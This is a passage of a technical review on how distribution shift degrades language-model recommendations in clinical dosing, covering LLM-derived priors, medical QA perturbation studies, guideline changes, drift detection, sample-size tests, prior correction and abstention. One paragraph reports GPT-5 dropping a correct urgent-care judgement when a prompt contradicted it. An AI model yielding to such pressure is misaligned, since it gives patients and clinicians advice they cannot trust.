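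*Large Language Model-Derived Priors Can Improve Bayesian Survival Analyses* (Evans, Felland and colleagues, 2025) compared survival in 28 patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. Eight had received conventional radiotherapy and twenty had received fewer, larger doses. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok each proposed a prior for the hazard ratio, which compares the death rates of the two groups. A ratio above one means patients given fewer, larger doses died at a higher rate. The chatbots' informative priors had medians of 1.54, 1.10 and 1.07, and a radiation oncologist judged them sensible.

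The reported hazard ratio hardly depends on the prior. It was 2.76 with a vague prior and between 2.68 and 2.74 with the chatbots' informative priors. These results don't fit the priors that Evans and colleagues list, though they take the similarity as a sign that the priors were conservative and the conclusion robust. Grok's prior was very narrow, with 95% of its probability between 0.89 and 1.28, and data from 28 patients can't outweigh it. Combining that prior with the result from the vague prior, and treating both as normal distributions on a log scale, gives a hazard ratio of about 1.1, but the paper reports 2.71. The same calculation gives about 1.7 for ChatGPT's wider prior. The software probably did not apply the priors as stated, in which case the study doesn't show what effect they have.

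These patients may have differed from those in the literature. The chatbots drew on published trials, while the 28 patients' own data point to a much worse outcome for the shorter course. If doctors chose the shorter course for sicker patients, for example, the relation between treatment and survival would differ from that in a randomised trial, which would be a conditional shift. But the sample is too small to tell, since the 95% interval under the vague prior runs from 0.99 to 10.4, which includes even Grok's median of 1.07. If the software had applied Grok's prior correctly, the prior would have hidden most of any such difference.

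Yang (2026), in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data*, treats the problem mathematically. A researcher uses a language model to estimate how people respond on average under several conditions, such as different wordings of a survey question. The model has learned the averages of a source population, and the researcher applies them to a target population. Yang proves that, with enough training data, this adds the following amount to the mean squared error:

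G = Σ p′ₖ (μ′ₖ − μₖ)²

Here μₖ and μ′ₖ are the average responses under condition k in the source and target populations, and p′ₖ is the share of condition k in the target. If the averages stay the same, a change in how common each condition is adds no error. Only a conditional shift, a change in the responses themselves, adds error. If no average moves by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, G is at most 0.0025, which Yang calls negligible.

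Even a small G may matter for a decision. In one of Yang's worked examples, 72% of people agree with a political statement under one framing and 78% under another. If the figures in the target population were 77% and 73%, G would be only 0.0025, but a campaign that relied on the model would choose the wrong framing. Small errors in the averages are most likely to change the choice when the options are close, though choosing the wrong one then also does less harm.

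Yang recommends checking the model against at least 500 responses from the target population before use. In this example the model's errors are −5 and +5 points, so the average bias is zero and a check on that average would miss the problem. The last step of the procedure would reveal it by comparing the model's estimate of the difference between framings with the difference among real people, but this step requires the human survey that the model was meant to replace. The worked examples are illustrations rather than experiments, so they involve no real target population. Yang excludes safety-critical applications from the scope of the results.

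### Altered medical questions

Multiple-choice medical questions are closer to the problem a clinic faces. Each has one best answer, and researchers can alter a question without changing its medical content.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions, and replaced the correct answer in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was the correct choice in 68 of them. Six models then answered the original and modified versions of those 68 questions, reasoning step by step.

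All six did worse on the altered questions. The table shows three of them, with figures in nats calculated from their accuracy. The calculation assumes four options per question, each letter correct equally often, and errors spread evenly over the wrong letters.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, altered | R, original (nats) | R, altered (nats) | Usable information, altered (nats) | Size of shift, at least (nats) |
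|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 1.04 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 1.16 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 0.69 | 0.07 | −0.28 | 0.31 |

Llama's accuracy fell by about half, but its recommendations lost 89% of their information, and their usable information became negative. The last column gives the minimum shift because it counts only how often the model was right, and an uneven pattern of errors could make the shift larger but not smaller. For o3-mini, the calculated shift is a tenth of its original R, but it removed 44% of the information.

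The paper's text and table disagree on which results belong to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. The accuracy of one of the three fell from 85% to 49%, almost the same change as in the invented clinic. It lost 84% of its information, compared with 70% in the clinic, because this test has fewer options, and with only four, being right half of the time is closer to chance.

These numbers are rough. With 68 questions, the 95% interval for DeepSeek-R1's loss of accuracy runs from 3 to 19 percentage points. The conversion also assumes that a reader sees only the letters. A reader who saw the text of the answers could notice that "None of the other answers" was always correct and answer every question without a model.

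Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models match familiar patterns instead of reasoning. A bias against "none of the others" could also explain part of the drop, since that answer is rarely right in ordinary exams. This is a shift in the cases that arrive, because the questions changed while the medical facts stayed the same. To a clinic that sees only the recommended letter, it looks like a conditional shift. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason at length, had the smallest drops, so newer models of this kind may be more robust. A clinic that offers its model a fixed list of doses should still check what happens when none of them is suitable.

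*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 questions in which a familiar pattern leads to the wrong answer. One describes a patient who takes a blood thinner, which suggests a brain haemorrhage, but who has no brain. The best models available at the end of 2024 scored between 48% and 52%, while five physicians averaged 66%.

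The questions were also hard for the physicians. On the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, DeepSeek-R1 was right 51% of the time and the physicians 36%. Since the questions have no unaltered versions, nobody can calculate how much information the models lost. The questions also come from a search for failures, so they don't show how often such cases would arise in a clinic.

Kim and colleagues measured the models' confidence by asking each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by up to ten days, and checking how often the answers agreed. Each model's answers agreed far more often than they were correct. Larger models were better calibrated but still overconfident. A clinic watching for a shift could therefore see consistent recommendations for unusual patients and wrongly conclude that they were reliable.

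### Changes that models withstood

Simple rewording does less harm. *BioPulse-QA* (2026) tested four models on biomedical questions before and after paraphrasing, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how well an answer matches the reference. Across 12 combinations of model and source, the score rose in seven, fell in four and stayed the same in one. The average change was less than 0.01, though individual changes ranged from a fall of 0.085 to a rise of 0.15. Typing errors changed the score by no more than 0.01 in seven of eight comparisons on drug labels and clinical trials. These scores cannot be converted into nats, because open answers have no fixed number of options.

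This robustness has exceptions. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) also found that rewording had a small average effect, but in one exam question, renaming the diagnostic tests broke the link between the question and the answers. Adding a false claim to the prompt could do more harm than rewording. Four models that had correctly classified one message as favourable to vaccination all changed their answer when the prompt included a false claim about immunity. *Context Matching is not Reasoning* tested eight models on four sets of clinical multiple-choice questions and found inconsistent answers when the format changed, particularly in smaller models.

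Stronger models show a similar mixture of robustness and failure. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max under several kinds of pressure, such as contradictory statements and emotional language. All four still recognised urgent cases, and did so equally well. But when a prompt contradicted the correct judgement, GPT-5 abandoned that judgement in 5 of 40 cases, while the other three kept to it. A clinic therefore can't assume that a model robust to one kind of pressure is robust in other ways.

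Missing information may matter more than wording. A team including the physician Marc Succi tested 21 models on 29 standard cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, according to *LLMs Fall Short on Clinical Reasoning Tasks*. Technology Networks' *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that every model named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given all the relevant facts. The models did poorly at earlier steps, such as listing possible diagnoses before test results were available.

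The two tasks differ, so the gap between them isn't a loss of information in the sense of R, but it matters when choosing reference cases. Someone who measures a model on complete case reports and then uses it on a patient's first visit has changed the cases the model receives, even if the patients are the same people.

### Guidelines that change with time and place

A revised guideline can cause a pure conditional shift, in which the patients stay the same but the best option for them changes. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from metastatic urothelial cancer, which starts in the lining of the urinary tract. In 2024, the European Association of Urology's guideline advised doctors to consider the drug sacituzumab govitecan when the cancer had progressed after chemotherapy and immunotherapy. The association removed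 this recommendation in 2025, after the drug's US approval for this use was withdrawn. A model that learned the 2024 version would keep recommending the drug to the same kind of patient.

Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, collected 16,501 medical questions and answers from systematic reviews, including 512 on which the medical consensus had changed over time. All eight models they tested relied on outdated knowledge. A score for the whole collection would hardly show this, because the changed questions make up only 3.1% of it and a model that got them all wrong could still score 97%. A clinic can check whether its model's prior is out of date by testing the changed recommendations separately.

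*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested whether models could identify the correct answer according to a guideline from a given year. Their accuracy on older versions was only 25% to 54% of their accuracy on current ones. This result is compatible with the seemingly opposite finding above, because a model can be more accurate on the latest guideline in its training text than on earlier ones and still be wrong about a change that came later or received little coverage. The result also means that naming a year in the prompt does not dependably make a model apply that year's standard.

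A model may lack the evidence for a change, or have it and fail to use it. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) separates these problems by giving models an old recommendation either alone or with the evidence from the updated guideline. When the evidence is in the prompt, the task no longer depends on what the model remembers, so any remaining error is a failure to revise.

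The most detailed comparison of countries is *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, by Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues at Google (2026). They built patient cases from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors with separate US and international editions. The main test had 3,200 cases. Another 731 cases had two reference answers, one for each edition, and 630 more covered guidance that the US edition had recently updated. They counted how often Gemini models' treatment plans received the top grade on a four-point scale.

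Web search raised this share by an average of 0.8 percentage points in the main test, but by 4.2 points on international guidance and 4.6 points on updated guidance. The larger gains suggest that the models' stored knowledge was less reliable for foreign or new recommendations. Search recovered only part of the loss, since the models still did much better when given the relevant guideline directly. Gemini models helped write the cases and graded the answers, so the tests could share some weaknesses of the models they assess, although Bergamaschi and colleagues calibrated the grading against physicians' ratings.

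The paired cases test conditional shift because the patient stays the same while the reference answer changes. They overstate the average effect of moving a model abroad, since the researchers included only points on which the editions disagree. They also leave out any change in how common each disease is.

When guidelines differ, the best option may still be the same. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) compares the rules for treating osteoporosis in the United States and in German-speaking countries. Both are meant to identify patients at high risk of fractures. The American rules combine bone density with a risk score based on about ten variables, while the German-language rules use about 50 variables in addition to bone density, age and sex. The paper attributes such differences partly to social and economic conditions and to preferences. If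 a model agrees less often with the local guideline, that does not necessarily mean R has fallen.

A model may also guess the country from the language of the prompt. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash gave different advice on how urgently to seek care depending on the language in which the patient wrote. When the prompt placed the patient in the United States, the model applied American norms. The study covers one model and has no reference answers, so it can't show which advice was better. A clinic could cause this kind of shift by accident, for example by testing a model in English and then letting patients describe their symptoms in their own language. Stating the patient's country in every prompt is a simple precaution.

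Test sets cover some countries much better than others. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) has many recommendations from the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, spread fairly evenly over medical specialties. It has relatively few from Japan, Taiwan, Hong Kong and mainland China, and they cover fewer specialties. A model's good average score on such a test set is weak evidence of how well it will perform in a specialty that the test set hardly covers for the clinic's country.

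## Detecting a shift in the deployment population

Reference data contain no new cases, so they can't reveal a shift, but they can show a clinic what to monitor. In an earlier example, accuracy fell to 50% because the share of complicated patients rose from 20% to 90%. A clinic that knows its model's accuracy for each kind of patient can count the complicated ones in the new population. By the method explained below, about four patients are enough to distinguish a 20% share from a 90% share with a 1% risk of error. If the model's accuracy for each kind hasn't changed, the clinic can calculate the fall in overall accuracy before it sees any outcomes.

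### What cases without outcomes reveal

The clinic can also count how often the model recommends each dose. Under the construction behind Proposition 3, the share of recommendations for doses 1 to 4 rises from 50% to 71%, which the clinic can detect from about 50 recommendations. Making half of the recommendations random for all patients alike lowers accuracy by the same amount. But the model still recommends each dose one time in eight, so the counts can't reveal this change however many recommendations the clinic collects.

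*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains that anything a monitor computes without outcomes depends only on the inputs. If the distribution of the inputs stays the same, so does the distribution of everything computed from them, including the model's recommendations and its confidence. In the paper's tests, a change only in the relation between inputs and outcomes left every label-free measure unchanged. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) also states that, without labels, an observer can detect a drift only if it also changes the inputs.

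When the recommendations do change, the clinic can't tell why from the counts alone. Suppose doses 1 to 4 make up 71% of recommendations. The model may now be choosing at random for patients whose best dose is 5 to 8, which would put its overall accuracy at 48.75%. Or the best dose may now be between 1 and 4 for 75% of patients, with the model still right 85% of the time. Both changes would produce the same frequency for every dose. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows that nobody can estimate accuracy from unlabelled cases without assumptions about the kind of shift. A method that estimates the error correctly when only the inputs have changed will get it wrong when only the frequencies of the right answers have changed, and vice versa.

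Unlabelled monitoring is still worthwhile because it takes few resources and some shifts are easy to detect. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors on two small Qwen models that choose among listed options. Each test stream had 200 ordinary cases followed by 200 cases that came partly or wholly from a changed environment. When all of the later cases came from a new subject area or included requests that no option covered, the best detectors raised an alarm in 97% to 100% of streams, within 2 to 13 cases. These detectors tracked either a score for the risk of error or each input's distance from familiar ones.

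The same detectors almost never noticed a change in how often each answer was the correct one, because each case still looked ordinary. A test that only counted the model's answers in windows of 50 cases caught this change in 95% of streams for the smaller model and 99% for the larger, after about 36 cases. It also raised false alarms in 6% and 10% of unchanged streams, against a target of 5%. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) had already studied how to detect this kind of change quickly without labels, assuming nothing else changes. A clinic can run such a count on its recommended doses at no extra cost, but it would miss the evenly spread loss of accuracy.

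### How many labelled cases a test needs

If the clinic has labelled cases, meaning cases for which it knows the best dose, it can use a sequential likelihood-ratio test to compare two hypotheses, for example that the model is still right 85% of the time or that it is now right 50% of the time. The clinic keeps a running total, adding ln(0.50/0.15), or 1.20, for each wrong recommendation and subtracting ln(0.85/0.50), or 0.53, for each right one. It stops when the total reaches ln 100, or 4.61, and concludes that accuracy has fallen, or when the total reaches −4.61, and concludes that it has not.

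If accuracy is still 85%, the total has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 4.61. This follows from Ville's inequality, which Shufaro and colleagues use in the proof of their burn-in bound. The same argument limits the opposite error to 1%. The clinic can therefore check the total after every patient, whereas checking an ordinary significance test that often would invalidate it.

When accuracy really is 50%, the total rises on average by 0.5 × 1.20 − 0.5 × 0.53, or 0.337 per case. That is the KL divergence of the shift with the deployment population first. The number of cases needed is therefore about

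n ≈ ln 100 / D(Q‖P) = 4.61 / 0.337 ≈ 14.

The true average is slightly higher, because the last case usually takes the total past the limit rather than exactly to it. Luck has a large effect on a test this short, since four wrong recommendations at the start are enough to conclude that accuracy has fallen, and nine right ones are enough to conclude that it hasn't.

| Accuracy in the new population | Information lost | Cases to detect the fall | Cases to rule it out if accuracy is still 85% |
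|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 14 | 17 |
| 60% | 54% | 25 | 31 |
| 70% | 35% | 64 | 75 |
| 80% | 13% | 510 | 550 |
| 83% | 5% | 3,040 | 3,140 |

A fall to 80% removes 13% of the information, and detecting it takes about 500 labelled cases. For small falls, the number of cases needed grows with the inverse square of the fall, so detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many.

Before testing, the clinic should choose the smallest fall in accuracy that matters to it. If it tests for a fall to 50% and accuracy has actually fallen to 75%, the total drifts downwards and the clinic will probably conclude that nothing has changed. A test for a fall to 80% avoids this problem, but it takes about 41 cases instead of 14 to detect a fall to 50%.

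These figures treat the reference accuracy of 85% as exact. A clinic that measured it on 100 cases knows only that accuracy is probably between 78% and 92%. The clinic can't detect a fall to 80%, because accuracy may have been 80% all along.

The test also requires that all the cases come from after the change. If the change could come at any time, a long run of good results beforehand could hide it. The usual remedy is a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, in which the clinic resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. With this method false alarms eventually occur, but with a limit of ln 100 they come on average no more than once in 100 cases.

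Overall accuracy is a poor guide to a model's accuracy in small groups. Suppose the model becomes wrong for every member of a group that makes up 2% of patients, about the share of people of African ancestry who carry the fifth DPYD variant. Overall accuracy falls from 85% to 83.3%, and a clinic needs more than 4,000 labelled cases to detect the drop. If the clinic knows who the carriers are and checks the model's accuracy on them separately, four wrong recommendations are enough to detect the problem.

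### Why labels are scarce in medicine

Each of the fourteen cases needs a known best dose, which one patient's outcome at one dose doesn't reveal. The clinic could watch the success rate of the recommended doses instead. Suppose the best dose succeeds 60% of the time and every other dose 40%. The fall in accuracy from 85% to 50% then lowers the success rate only from 57% to 50%, and detecting that takes about 465 patients. Detecting a fall in accuracy to 80% takes more than 22,000. Even a clear fall in the success rate might not mean that the recommendations have become less accurate, because the new patients may respond less well to every dose. Giving some patients a different dose at random would separate these explanations, but those patients would get a dose that the clinic believes is worse.

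5-FU is a favourable case because a blood test measures exposure to the drug. In the simple dosing model of Shufaro and colleagues, exposure is proportional to dose, so the clinic can estimate exposure at any dose from one measurement. A patient whose exposure is 16 mg·h/L at 2,000 mg per square metre would reach 24 at 3,000, inside the target window of 20 to 30. The resulting label is approximate, since exposure in the same patient varies by about 20% from cycle to cycle and the body clears the drug less efficiently at high concentrations. If 10% of the labels were wrong in both populations, with the errors spread evenly, the clinic would need about 21 cases instead of 14 to detect the fall to 50%. It would be worse if the dosing model fitted the new patients badly, because the labels would then shift together with the recommendations.

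Most treatments have no such measurement, so the labels must come from a panel of specialists who review each case. The weakness of such a panel, as described earlier, is that the specialists may rely on the same outdated guideline as the model.

### Correcting for a changed frequency of best options

One kind of shift can be corrected without any labels. If the only change is in how often each dose is best, and the model behaves as before for patients with a given best dose, Bayes' rule gives the new reading of a recommendation:

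q(b | m) ∝ p(b | m) × q(b) / p(b)

Here p refers to the reference population and q to the deployment population, and the clinic rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose dose 4 becomes best for 47% of patients and the other seven doses share the rest equally. After a recommendation of dose 4, the chance that dose 4 is best is then 97%, up from 85%. After a recommendation of dose 5, there is a 76% chance that dose 5 is best and a 12% chance that dose 4 is.

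The clinic doesn't know that dose 4 is best in 47% of its cases, but it can estimate this share by expectation-maximisation (EM). It starts from the reference frequencies, applies the formula to every unlabelled case and averages the resulting probabilities. This average is a new estimate of how often each dose is best. The clinic puts it back into the formula and repeats the process until the estimate stops changing. With many cases, the estimate for dose 4 rises from 12.5% to 36%, then 44% and 46%, and settles at 47%.

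In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) trace this method to Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) and apply it to models that return a probability for each option on a list, including a commercial model called Jev. These models are zero-shot, meaning they were not trained on the task, so there are no training frequencies to use for p(b). Iqbal and colleagues instead used the implicit prior, which is the average of the model's own probabilities over a set of unlabelled reference cases.

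The implicit prior can be far from the truth. In the reference cases from a collection of financial news, 59.5% of the sentences were neutral, but Jev gave "neutral" an average probability of only 41%. The correction works better with 41% as the starting frequency than with the true figure, because Jev's average would still be 41% in an unchanged population. The correction then barely changes the probabilities in that population and responds only to real changes. A clinic or company that entered 59.5% would mistake the difference for evidence that neutral sentences had become rarer, and would lower a probability that was already too low.

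The results agree with this reasoning. Iqbal and colleagues simulated shifts by resampling the test sets, and measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. For Jev on financial news, the error under shift was 0.107 without correction, 0.089 with the implicit prior and 0.172 with the true prior. On a hate-speech test, the implicit prior reduced the error from 0.271 to 0.254. The true prior increased the error for every zero-shot model on both test sets. That comparison was exploratory, added after the main results were known. On the three other test sets, where Jev was already well calibrated, the correction made no statistically significant difference.

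The error fell much further, to 0.038 on financial news and 0.071 on hate speech, when Iqbal and colleagues recalibrated Jev on labelled reference cases before applying EM. Most of the improvement came from correcting errors that were present before the shift.

The clinic in the running example uses a table measured on reference cases to interpret the model's recommendations. That table is calibrated in the reference population, so its implicit prior equals the true frequency of each dose there. The distinction between implicit prior and true frequency matters to a clinic that uses the model's own stated probabilities instead.

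The correction fails when the relation between the best dose and the recommendation has changed. In the Proposition 3 construction, each dose is still best for one patient in eight, but EM attributes the changed recommendations to a change in the patients and estimates that one of doses 1 to 4 is best for 75% of them. Applying this correction lowers the clinic's usable information from 0.03 nats to −0.20, so the clinic would have done better to keep its original prior. Iqbal and colleagues describe their results as an optimistic case because their simulations use resampling, which changes only the frequencies and so can't produce this failure.

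EM also can't raise a probability of zero. Jev, which returns rounded probabilities, gave the right answer a probability of zero in 0.4% to 7% of test cases, depending on the test set. EM can't recover the right answer in those cases, or when it is missing from the list of options.

### Abstaining when the model is likely to be wrong

A clinic can also let the model answer only when it is likely to be right, and refer the other patients to a specialist. The confidence threshold is hard to choose. Iqbal and colleagues set thresholds on reference cases and found that simulated shifts raised the error rate among accepted answers by at most 2.3 percentage points on average, but individual shifts raised it by up to 35 points.

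Saeed and colleagues tested abstention under a wider range of shifts. The ordinary cases came from four tasks, including sorting news by topic and answering science questions. The ten changed environments included new subject areas, changes in how often each answer was right, requests that none of the specific options covered, and altered lists of options. The table shows accuracy for the original 0.6-billion- and 4-billion-parameter models, and their calibration error before and after training on the ordinary tasks and rescaling their confidence.

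| Test | 0.6B: accuracy | 0.6B: calibration error, before → after | 4B: accuracy | 4B: calibration error, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 73.3% | 0.178 → 0.018 | 91.1% | 0.084 → 0.038 |
| Bank customers' requests, 77 options | 18.4% | 0.472 → 0.108 | 55.4% | 0.400 → 0.128 |
| Financial tweets, 20 options | 27.6% | 0.582 → 0.114 | 60.2% | 0.375 → 0.167 |
| School and university subjects (MMLU) | 43.4% | 0.346 → 0.095 | 71.0% | 0.260 → 0.077 |
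| News topics, very uneven frequencies | 78.0% | 0.187 → 0.048 | 86.3% | 0.134 → 0.049 |
| Half of requests outside the listed topics | 68.0% | 0.189 → 0.153 | 86.8% | 0.119 → 0.066 |
| Misleading near-copy of an option added | 59.3% | 0.278 → 0.077 | 89.7% | 0.095 → 0.075 |

Part of the fall in accuracy reflects harder tasks with more options, so it isn't a loss of information in the sense of R. The calibration errors are more informative. On the bank requests, the original 4B model was right 55% of the time and may have been about 95% confident on average. Training and rescaling reduced the average calibration error under shift from 0.289 to 0.087 for the smaller model and from 0.182 to 0.078 for the larger. They raised the smaller model's average accuracy from 57.5% to 64.2% but left the larger one's almost unchanged, so the larger model's calibration improved without a gain in information.

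To decide when the language model should answer, Saeed and colleagues trained a small statistical model to predict errors from signals such as the gap between the two most probable options. They split a labelled calibration set, which included two extra tasks as stand-ins for a shift, into two halves. They used the first half to train the error predictor and choose a series of candidate thresholds for answering, then tested the thresholds on the second half, from strictest to most permissive. A threshold passed if the error rate among answered cases was below the target, say 10%, with 90% confidence. They stopped at the first failure and certified the last threshold that had passed. If none passed, the language model answered nothing.

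Certification needs a fair number of cases even when the model makes no mistakes. The formula that Saeed and colleagues use requires 22 answered cases without an error to certify an error rate below 10%, 45 for a rate below 5%, and 230 for a rate below 1%.

The certificate holds only if the calibration cases and the new cases are exchangeable, meaning that swapping one for another would not change the probability of the data as a whole. Independent cases from one population meet this condition, but cases from before and after a shift generally do not. Saeed and colleagues state that no such guarantee is possible for unseen shifts, and instead report how often the error rate exceeded the target.

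With a target of 10%, a version that used only the uncertainty signals exceeded it in 5 of 27 tests for the smaller model and 3 of 27 for the larger, and answered 38% and 56% of the shifted cases, respectively. A threshold on the highest probability, certified in the same way, exceeded the target in 15 tests for the smaller model and 5 for the larger. With a target of 5%, the full system never exceeded it, but only because it answered almost nothing.

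Abstention works only while the score separates right answers from wrong ones. On the bank requests and the tweets, 30% to 60% of the smaller model's answers were wrong even among the 5% in which it was most confident. When Saeed and colleagues removed the right option from the list, so that every answer was wrong, the full system abstained in only about 40% of cases. For the larger model, this share ranged from 14% to 72% across training runs. A clinic therefore can't rely on the model to abstain when its list contains no suitable dose.

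With new labels, the clinic can obtain a new certificate. Saeed and colleagues retrained the models on three of the changed tasks and certified a threshold for each with 160 new labelled cases. On requests outside the listed topics, the smaller model answered 45% of cases with an error rate of 4.5%, and the larger answered 67% with an error rate of 3.5%. On the tweets, the smaller model answered only 1% of cases and got 40% of those wrong, while the larger answered 7% and got 27% of those wrong. A certificate based on 160 cases can therefore fail even in the population where the clinic obtained it.

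### A checklist

The checks below are ordered from least to most effort. The numbers are for the clinic, with 85% accuracy in the reference population and a 1% risk of error unless stated otherwise.

| Step | Check | What it can rule out | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirm that the model version, prompt, language and list of doses are the same as in testing | Changes that the clinic made itself, such as a reordered list | Any change in the patients or in medical knowledge |
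| 2 | Compare the descriptions of new patients with those of reference cases | A large change in recorded characteristics | A change in something unrecorded, such as an untested gene variant |
| 3 | Count how often the model recommends each dose, in at least 50 cases | A large change in these frequencies, including the one in the Proposition 3 construction | A loss of accuracy that affects all doses alike |
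| 4 | Establish the best dose for about 17 new patients | A fall in accuracy to 50% | A fall to 75% or 80% |
| 5 | Continue to about 550 patients, with a test designed for a fall to 80% | A fall in accuracy to 80% or below | Smaller falls, and complete failure in a group of 2% of patients |
| 6 | If the frequencies in step 3 changed, check accuracy separately for each best dose before correcting for them | A large change in the model's behaviour for a given best dose, which would make the correction harmful | Small changes for doses that are seldom best |
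| 7 | Certify an abstention threshold on labelled cases from the new population | An error rate above the target among answered cases, with 90% confidence | A higher error rate after the next shift |
| 8 | Keep recording outcomes at the recommended doses | A large and lasting fall in the success rate, after several hundred patients | Worse recommendations hidden by patients who respond better to every dose |

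## Limiting how much the decision depends on the prior

A clinic that can't rule out a shift can still use its prior without trusting it completely. It can give the prior less weight from the start or set the weight based on outcomes, and it can keep a cautious treatment rule in reserve. Each of these has a drawback if the prior turns out to be as good as it was in testing.

### Mixing the prior with a vague one

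A robust mixture divides the weight between the model's prior and a vague prior, which favours no option. Suppose the clinic gives each prior half the weight. After a recommendation of dose 4, the probability that dose 4 is best is 0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 12.5%, or 48.75%, and each other dose gets 7.3%.

| Accuracy in the new population | Usable information, unrevised prior (nats) | Usable information, half-and-half mixture (nats) |
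|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1.365 | 1.077 |
| 50% | 0.077 | 0.413 |
| 30% | −0.659 | 0.034 |
| 12.5% (chance) | −1.304 | −0.298 |

If nothing has changed, the mixture loses 0.29 nats per patient, about a fifth of the information. At an accuracy of 50%, it recovers almost all the information that survived the shift, but only because 48.75% happens to be close to the true accuracy. With a gap of 20 percentage points between doses, the mixture also shortens the estimated burn-in after a wrong recommendation from 45 cycles to 23, which is still longer than the 12-cycle course of treatment.

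The clinic can also let the weight change as evidence arrives. If w is the current weight of the model's prior, Bayes' rule gives the new weight as

w′ = w p₁ / [ w p₁ + (1 − w) p₀ ],

where p₁ is the probability that the model's prior gave to what the clinic then observed, and p₀ is the probability that the vague prior gave to it. Suppose the model names dose 4, and the clinic later establishes that dose 7 was best. The model's prior gave dose 7 a probability of 0.0214 and the vague prior gave it 0.125. With equal starting weights, w′ is 0.0214/(0.0214 + 0.125), or 15%. A correct recommendation would have raised the weight from 50% to 87%.

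A single treatment cycle gives much weaker evidence. If the best dose succeeds 60% of the time and the others 40%, one failure at the recommended dose lowers the weight only from 50% to 43%.

Updating the weight matters only if the clinic carries it over to the next patient, because within one patient's treatment the mixture behaves exactly like a single prior with 48.75% on the recommended dose. When the weight is carried over, the mixture gives the observed sequence at least half the probability that the better of its two components gives it. Its total log loss therefore exceeds that component's by at most ln 2 (0.69 nats), however many patients there are. In an unchanged population, the extra loss from a fixed half-and-half mixture passes that limit within three patients on average.

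But a mixture can only reweight its components. On average, each labelled case changes the log of the weight ratio by the usable information. At 50% accuracy that is +0.077 nats, so in the long run the weight drifts erratically towards the unrevised 85% prior. The clinic eventually gets 0.077 nats per patient, less than it would get from the fixed mixture.

Adding a third component that treats recommendations as 50% reliable fixes this. It gains 0.337 nats per labelled case on the unrevised prior, the same rate as in the sequential test for a fall to 50%. With equal starting weights, the limit on total loss rises only to ln 3, or 1.10 nats.

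### An audit of priors from language models

Schmidli and colleagues proposed robust mixtures in 2014 for clinical trials that borrow information about the control group from earlier trials. One component of the mixture uses the earlier results to predict how the new control patients will respond. The other is vague, and it gets most of the weight if those patients respond differently from the earlier ones.

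Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, apply the same idea to language models. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite for a mean and standard deviation for the effect of each of several named features on an outcome. They then used these as priors in regressions with as few as 20 training cases.

Four of the six test problems used real California house prices, a partly simulated version of the same data, diabetes patient records and a breast cancer dataset. The fifth used 1,434 New York home sales from May and June 2026, which the models could not have memorised because their training had ended earlier. The sixth was a stress test with randomly drawn true effects, so the models' prior information was unrelated to them.

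Zou and Liu compared three ways of using the prior. The first takes the model's means and standard deviations as stated. The second keeps the means but estimates the prior's width from the training data. For uncorrelated features, the variance of this prior is the average squared gap between the data's estimates and the model's means, minus the part that sampling noise explains. If the average squared gap is 0.10 and noise explains 0.04 of it, the variance is 0.06, and the final estimate lies 60% of the way from the model's mean to the data's estimate. The third is a robust mixture with a vague prior centred on zero.

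The table shows the typical prediction error with 20 training cases, next to that of the best prior that used no language model.

| Data | Best prior without a language model | Model's prior as stated | Width set by the data | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York sales | 1.074 | 1.011 | 1.019 | 1.020 |
| Diabetes | 0.852 | 0.846 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| California, partly simulated | 0.714 | 0.691 | 0.708 | 0.707 |
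| California, real | 1.726 | 2.162 | 2.171 | 2.171 |

The model's prior clearly helped in New York, reducing the error by 5.8%, but the advantage was gone by 100 training cases. A few extreme cases account for the poor result on the real California data. Without them, the model's prior had the lowest error. On the breast cancer data, Claude's prior improved predictions and Gemini's made them worse.

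In the stress test, the prior as stated raised the log loss by 0.095 nats per case compared with the vague prior alone. Estimating the prior's width from the data reduced this increase to 0.023 nats, and the mixture reduced it to 0.010. The mixture still gave the language model's component a weight of about 54%, because 20 cases were too few to reject it. With 50 cases, the remaining increase was 0.003 nats.

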